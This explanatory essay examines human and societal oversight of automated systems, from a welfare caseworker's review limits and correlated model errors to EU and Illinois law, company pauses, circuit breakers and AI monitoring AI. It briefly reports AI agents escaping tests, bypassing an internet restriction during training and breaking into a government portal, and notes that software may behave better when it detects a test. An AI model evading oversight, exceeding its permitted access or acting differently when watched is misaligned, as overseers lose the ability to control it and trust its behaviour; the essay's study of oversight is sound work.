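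People in such jobs may sense how little control they have. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than people who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. That feeling is accurate, but it won't stop a manager or a court from blaming them. It may also lead them to stop trying, although the finding is about what people felt, not how hard they worked.

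Holding overseers to account can make them less effective. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who expects to explain her decisions may pay more attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may accept a decision she believes is wrong. An office could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the overseer overrode the software.

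### Better training, time and design

The caseworker's oversight might work if her job were better designed, and researchers have suggested several ways to improve it. She could record her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, which in some experiments helped people use advice better. Her training could include examples of the software's mistakes. The software could decide the clear cases and send her only the uncertain ones. Airports use another method, in which X-ray machines occasionally insert a false image of a weapon into a picture of a bag. This keeps the staff alert and measures how many weapons they would miss.

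The main drawback is the time this takes. With 20 minutes for each case instead of two, the caseworker could read the file and telephone the claimant, but she would get through only 21 cases a day. The office would need ten caseworkers to review all 210 cases this way, and it probably bought the software to avoid employing them. If it keeps one caseworker, the software has to choose her 21 cases. Suppose these include 6 of the day's 10 mistakes, and she corrects 5 of them. Five people still receive a wrong decision, four of them without a human having looked at their case. But to do better with two minutes for each case, she would have to find at least 6 of the 10 mistakes on screens that don't show what went wrong.

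This arrangement can miss cases where the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The cleaner's case might look clear, for example, because her income really was above the limit that month. If the caseworker also checked two of the other 189 cases at random each day, she would find one of the four hidden mistakes about once every 24 working days. These checks would be too few to protect most claimants, but they could reveal a recurring fault within a few months.

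Green accepts that better design could help somewhat but doubts it can fully solve the problem. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the ironies of automation in 1983. Organisations automate a task because machines do it better than people, and then ask people to check the machines, which is harder than the original task. People who no longer do the task also lose practice, a danger that the studies of doctors using AI were designed to measure.

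Bainbridge's point is most persuasive when the person and the machine work from the same information. A caseworker who sees only the same income figure as the software has little to add. If she telephones the cleaner, she learns at once about the back pay, which the software can't work out from that figure, however good its arithmetic. The update by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for this. Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, even compared with the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues regard this finding as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

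Overseers also have to want to do the job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research on job satisfaction to recommend that designers help overseers master the task and see their contribution as meaningful. This should make them more likely to have intentions that fit the role. The advice seems sensible, but workshops about what people want from the job don't measure how many mistakes they would catch. An office won't know whether its oversight works until it tests this, for example by planting known mistakes among its cases, as airports do, and counting how many its caseworkers correct. It could then publish the results.

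### Oversight as a human capacity

Better design still assumes that the overseer can judge what she sees. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that laws take this ability for granted and offer no way to develop it. They want societies to treat oversight as a human capacity that combines knowledge of AI, ethical judgment and awareness of what people need. It includes the ability to pause before acting and to question one's motives for accepting what a system offers. Schools, professional training and adult education would teach it.

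This view has two advantages. First, most people encounter AI in feeds, apps and official letters rather than as trained overseers, and a claimant who can recognise and challenge a wrong decision provides a check that the office does not control. Second, good judgment may remain useful when the software changes, whereas a manual for one program soon goes out of date.

The evidence for this educational approach is thin, however. Xie and Cullen present a theory and are still developing ways to measure the capacity. They expect education to cost less than constantly revising rules and audits, but give no figures. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still followed bad advice, although a short course is a weak test of a proposal for education that begins in school. European legislators have meanwhile weakened the AI Act's requirement that organisations ensure their staff understand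 AI well enough. Since the Digital Omnibus, organisations need only take measures to support that understanding.

Education could improve the caseworker's knowledge, attention and motives, which are three of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. It would do little for the fourth, her power to change the outcome. Even her knowledge depends on having time to open the file. She might understand exactly what was wrong with her job and still have only two minutes for the next case, because her managers set that limit and she cannot overrule them.

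## How a whole society can oversee its digital systems

Even if every benefits office, bank and hospital redesigned jobs like the caseworker's well, the country might still oversee its digital systems badly. Good overseers can all miss the same fault, and some harms are too spread out for any of them to notice.

### A hundred careful reviewers

Suppose that 100 hospitals use the same software to decide which patients to see first. Each hospital has a reviewer with a 1 in 10 chance of missing a given flaw. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

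**(1/10)^100 = 10^−100**

which is as good as never. But suppose they all have the same blind spot, perhaps because they took the same course. Then either everybody sees the flaw or nobody does, and the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 10.

| | Independent misses | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular hospital misses the flaw | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Average number of hospitals that miss it | 10 | 10 |
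| Chance that all 100 miss it | 10^−100 | 1 in 10 |

An inspector who assessed each hospital separately would find the same miss rate in both cases. She would have to compare hospitals to discover the difference. This is an example of the composition problem, where overseeing each system well is not enough to oversee all of them well together.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between the two columns. Adding more reviewers does not help with flaws that none of them can recognise, as with copies of one AI model checking code. Independence also depends on people sharing what they find to be of help. If 90 hospitals catch a flaw, the other ten are no safer until somebody tells them.

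If every hospital makes the sensible choice to buy the most accurate AI reviewer on the market, they all buy the same one and share any blind spots it has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than if they had all relied on less precise but independent judgments.

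Buying AI models from different suppliers may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

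Even forecasters who have never influenced one another will make correlated errors, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. This makes some of the evidence less alarming than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

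Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Many of these people may have been unsuitable, and human recruiters would probably have agreed about some of them. But a firm could not tell from its own records whether the people it rejected had been rejected everywhere else.

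Harm can also build up when no one has missed an obvious error. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a welfare system can disadvantage a group even if claimants can contest each decision. Suppose 200 benefits offices each wrongly refuse one cleaner a month because their pay is irregular. Staff in each office would see what looks like an occasional mistake, but there would be 2,400 wrongful refusals a year nationally.

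### Putting society in the loop

Somebody has to look at the whole system and decide what counts as a fault when different groups want different things. According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), the need to make this decision distinguishes overseeing a machine that affects a whole society from overseeing other machines.

In his account, a human in the loop can notice when a system misbehaves and correct it, and gives people someone to hold responsible. This is enough when everybody agrees on the goal. Passengers, airlines and people on the ground all want an autopilot to land the plane safely. But the software in millions of driverless cars might protect passengers by exposing pedestrians to more risk. Before anyone can oversee it, people have to agree on how to balance competing values, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. Rahwan sums this up as

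**society in the loop = human in the loop + social contract**

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement in which people accept an authority's power in return for its protection and keep some way to hold it to account.

The hospital software might shorten the average wait by moving appointments to city clinics, but make patients in villages wait longer. A reviewer cannot settle whether that is a flaw, so patients' groups, staff and taxpayers would have to bargain over it. A parliament or health ministry would turn the result into a rule, for example that nobody may wait more than 12 weeks, and auditors would check that the software followed it.

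Rahwan discusses several ways to find out what people want and to enforce it. He and his colleagues collected more than 30 million answers to an online survey about what driverless cars should do when they cannot avoid hurting someone. Another method, based on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask people which rule they would choose if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. For enforcement, Rahwan proposes auditors who test how software behaves, since its code may reveal little. They might send invented job applications to a hiring program and compare the results. Software may detect a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, so auditors also need to monitor it in ordinary use.

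A survey can't replace bargaining, however, because respondents give up nothing and their answers bind nobody. A company can ask millions of users for their views and then do as it likes. Rahwan accepts that the public cannot be well informed about every policy, but he thinks it should shape the values by which people judge experts and algorithms. He also observes that citizens in a democracy can replace the people who run its institutions. This ability matters more than the survey methods because it gives groups some power when they bargain.

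### Seeing, deciding, intervening and correcting

Overseeing digital systems across a society involves four tasks, and different institutions usually do them.

| Task | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Finding out what systems are doing across the whole society | Regulators who collect incident reports, auditors, researchers, journalists |
| Deciding | Settling what is acceptable and who should bear the costs | Parliaments, ministers, courts |
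| Intervening | Making someone change or stop a system | Regulators, courts, the companies that run the systems |
| Correcting | Repairing the damage and changing the rules or institutions that failed | Courts, public inquiries, parliaments, voters |

Doing one task well does not make up for neglecting another. Australian officials could have closed the Medicare statistics portal at any time, but for almost three months they did not know that an agent had broken into it. Subpostmasters saw the problem with the British Post Office's Horizon system years before anyone able to intervene would listen to them.

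European regulators also had serious difficulty seeing what AI systems were doing. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that AI companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents cannot fix this by itself, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

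### What the laws and promises of 2026 allow

The European Commission has the widest powers of any body considered here. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many different products. *Article 91* allows the Commission to request documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk to the whole EU, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. *Article 93* allows it to request that the company reduce a risk, or restrict the sale of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

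*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than 9 billion euros. The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding instead of pursuing the case further.

So far the EU's AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' escapes from tests, and on 6 November it sent them more questions. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings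 that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some argue the AI Act does not cover models that companies are still testing. A Commission official agreed that the Act does not apply during testing, but said it does apply once a model gets out and affects the European market. Even on the official's reading, the Commission can intervene in a test only after it has gone wrong, so its control over deployment in Europe is much stronger than its control over development.

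In July 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to pass a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring these companies to hire an independent auditor every year. They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification.

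An auditor can catch a company that says one thing and does another. But the company hires the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. The company also writes its own risk plan, so it might pass an audit by following a weak plan. Before the governor signed the law, Tech Jack Solutions warned that there were not yet enough auditors able to do the work.

The audits may also come too late. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. By then Congress may have overridden it. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the Illinois law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*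 (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep stronger rules. Congress had not settled the matter by early December.

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could notice problems sooner than annual auditors, and might see a dangerous tendency while a model is still in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. But outsiders whom a company invites have no authority to stop anything they find, and they depend on the company for access, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack did.

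The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies even more. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, use independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. It could still be useful, because directors who receive a worrying report can order the company to act. But directors mainly answer to shareholders, and the accord gives the people who depend on the models no way to replace those directors.

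| Instrument | Main power | Who holds it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Seeing, and intervening by restricting or withdrawing a model | European Commission | In force, but the Commission had confirmed only information requests |
| Illinois law | Seeing, through annual audits | Auditors that companies hire | Due to take effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Seeing, during development | Outsiders that companies admit | A promise by Anthropic and OpenAI |
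| White House accord | Seeing and intervening within a company | Company boards | A voluntary agreement |

The Commission is the only public authority in the table that can take a model off the market. None of the four instruments clearly authorizes anyone outside a company to stop it from training an unreleased model.

### Who can stop development

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models meant for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet restriction during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of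 top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. But they were short or let the company decide when to resume, and outsiders had few ways to check what had stopped. Each company also has to consider investors. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in November, and CBS News reports that almost a third of the filing concerned the risks its models could pose.

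Amodei wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development and governments to cooperate internationally. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, but if all companies slow down together, each loses less. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

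Supporters of a slowdown argue that developers cannot yet reliably contain their most capable agents and need time to build and test safeguards. Officials in Brussels have warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If a mistake could be irreversible, a delay of a few months may do little harm by comparison.

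Opponents of a pause answer that rivals would keep developing AI. American dominance in AI is a central aim of Trump's policy, and a country that paused alone could lose its lead to one with weaker safeguards. Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks. There is also reason to distrust the companies, because those already ahead would gain if everyone agreed to slow down. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break competition law.

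Competition from rival countries is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against stopping for a few weeks to fix a known fault. The leading companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the terms of a slowdown. Governments therefore have a role, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) mentions an "AI Kill Switch Act", which was one of more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures.

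One advantage Trump has over the chief executives is that citizens elected him. They can also elect people who disagree with him. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary, voter surveys linked the result partly to worries about AI and data centres. Elections can therefore correct AI policy, but they are slow, they decide every other issue at the same time, and they exclude people abroad who use the same models.

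### Institutions slower than machines

The European Commission sent its follow-up questions to the companies 108 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. At the rate they worked during the attack, the agents could have taken about 400,000 more actions before the questions arrived.

Engin and colleagues think this gap is built into modern government. Voters, parliaments and auditors grant or review authority at fixed intervals, while software changes and acts all the time. They write that a parliament that checks on oversight once a session "is reviewing a historical record". An annual audit has the same weakness if a company replaces its models every few months.

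Some delay in government decisions is useful, although governments could work faster. Patients in villages need time to learn about a new appointment rule, organise and object. If officials approved the rule within a minute, nobody else could take part in the decision.

Stock exchanges partly avoid this problem by setting rules slowly in advance and applying them automatically. After the crash of October 1987, American regulators and exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Share trading across the United States now normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the markets close for the day. Trading stopped at the first threshold on four days in March 2020. During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market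 gave buyers time to return, and prices there began to recover.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The thresholds were so close together that after the first pause investors rushed to sell before the market shut. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the scheme within a week of its launch.

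A similar rule could protect the hospitals. If the software refused twice its usual share of patients in an hour, it would automatically stop issuing refusals and go back to the previous version while staff investigated. Officials, doctors and patients could debate the threshold for months beforehand, and the software would still apply it within a second.

AI is harder to stop safely than a stock market. An exchange can halt trading centrally, guided by prices that everyone can see. AI agents run on many companies' computers, and no single number measures whether they are under control. Most share sales can wait 15 minutes, but a pause that long could endanger some patients whose care depends on AI.

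False alarms would also be common if the rule covered many systems. Suppose monitors check 1,000 systems every hour and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. They would make 24,000 checks a day and stop about 2.4 healthy systems. A higher threshold would reduce this number but let real faults run longer. Somebody has to decide which harm is worse, and the people who would suffer it should have a say. A circuit breaker would also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as one wrongly refused cleaner per office each month.

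### Regulators who know too little or can do too much

Regulators may not understand what they oversee. Engin and colleagues give the example of Basel II, a set of international banking rules under which large banks disclosed their own risk models. Regulators often lacked the skill to judge whether the models worked, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. The EU's AI Office could face the same problem. Christoph describes it as understaffed and notes that very few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. He cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

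But regulators do not have to know as much as the companies. A drug regulator makes the manufacturer produce evidence and refuses approval if the evidence is poor, without discovering medicines or running most of the trials itself. AI regulators could use the same approach, though they would need enough experts to recognise poor evidence. Uuk reports that three policy organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, have asked the EU to build this capacity, because its most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves.

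Companies may also capture a regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. This can happen because the regulator needs their information and its staff may hope to work for them later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the approach shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard. A company can want sensible rules, or a single set of rules across the country, so this support doesn't prove capture. It would be more worrying if companies praised the shared approach while getting legislators to remove the parts that cost them most, such as outside audits.

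Industry groups prefer one national standard because complying with many different laws is expensive. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws would hurt startups. Her concern is reasonable for chatbot laws, which may affect small companies, but weaker for the Illinois safety law, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

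The composition problem also gives states a reason to have different laws. If every state copied the same definition of a dangerous incident, they would all overlook whatever it left out. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a related case for letting states experiment. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A federal law that set minimum standards and let states add to them would keep some of this variety but make compliance more complicated.

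A regulator strong enough to control AI companies could become dangerous. An agency that could read any company's code and switch off any model might use these powers against a newspaper or an opposition party. Russia used such power more mildly when it promoted its national messenger, Max. Engin and colleagues use "authoritarian efficiency" to describe a state that can act but lacks legitimacy, and "institutional impotence" to describe one that has legitimacy but cannot act.

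Dividing the four tasks between institutions reduces this danger. An inspectorate could investigate models without having the power to ban them. A regulator could order a short emergency halt, and a court would have to approve any extension. Parliament could set the rules and dismiss the regulator's head. The regulator could publish its reasons once it was safe to do so. Because this division would slow some decisions, the halt should take effect before the court reviews it and expire automatically unless the court extends it. Dividing the tasks would not protect citizens from a government that already controlled the courts and parliament.

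### When AI oversees AI

No agency could employ enough people to watch everything every agent does, so societies will probably need AI to do much of the monitoring. Hugging Face, for example, used a language model to detect the July attack. Rahwan discusses "oversight programs" that would watch other algorithms and raise an alarm when, for instance, a news feed's bias exceeded a set limit.

Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests. People then have to oversee the AI doing this work, and the paper warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify its oversight.

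Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model to judge other models' answers, it underrated models that were more accurate than itself. It also overrated less accurate ones, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A regulator that used an older model to assess a newer and better one might therefore mark correct answers as errors and miss the mistakes that both models made.

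These results are a reason to test AI overseers rather than do without them. A regulator could plant faults for them to find, as airports do when testing their staff. It could also compare their verdicts with those of human experts and choose models whose errors overlap least. It would still need some checks that don't rely on language models, such as fixed limits on what an agent can access. Better tests could make AI overseers reliable at finding faults, but would not settle whether they should make the final decision on how to respond.

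### A core of authority that people may not delegate

Engin and colleagues argue that people must keep some decisions for themselves however good AI becomes. Their "non-delegable core" covers decisions that affect fundamental rights, use the state's power to coerce people, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can write down as rules in advance. They give bail, welfare and child protection as examples.

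The argument starts from the idea that whoever exercises public authority must be accountable, which means that others can punish, remove or overrule them. An algorithm can produce a record and an explanation, but it cannot bear responsibility. Engin and colleagues conclude that in these cases a responsible person must take part in the decision itself, and that reviewing the results afterwards is not enough. Their conclusion does not depend on people making better decisions than machines.

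Engin and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people already decide by writing the rules that the software follows. Engin and colleagues answer that decisions in the core are those the rules don't settle. The second is that another AI system could check the one making the decision. They reply that this makes the chain of responsibility longer, but it still doesn't end in a person who can answer for the decision. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without making anyone accountable for them.

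The danger of losing human oversight grows as software improves, because officials have less reason to question it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human checks from automated notices telling people to repay welfare benefits. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, to establish who was accountable.

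Robodebt only partly supports the argument. The inquiry could hold people responsible for the scheme even though nobody had decided each case, so accountability does not always require a person in every decision. But the inquiry came years after people had received the debt demands. A responsible official with more than two minutes to look at each case might have noticed the problem sooner.

The core of decisions reserved for humans may also be too broad. A speed camera that automatically sends a fine uses the state's power to coerce, yet many people would accept this as long as a human hears appeals. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundaries in each field for others to work out. A narrower rule would require a person to decide before serious harm becomes irreversible, and a named person to answer for every automated decision. It would let software send the speeding fine but not decide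 to take a child away from her parents.

Engin and colleagues extend the core to harm that builds up over many decisions. A platform's decision to remove one post may matter little, but millions of removals can narrow what a society is able to discuss. No official could take part in all of these decisions, so they want an institution that continuously monitors the overall pattern and has the power to correct it. Machines would help with the monitoring, while people would remain responsible for the judgment.

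The same division would work for the hospitals' circuit breaker. Software could suspend the appointment system for an hour, because staff can reverse the suspension and waiting for a meeting might harm patients. A named official would decide whether to restart the system or withdraw it permanently, and a court could overrule her. Parliament would choose the threshold and could change it after hearing from patients who had waited too long.
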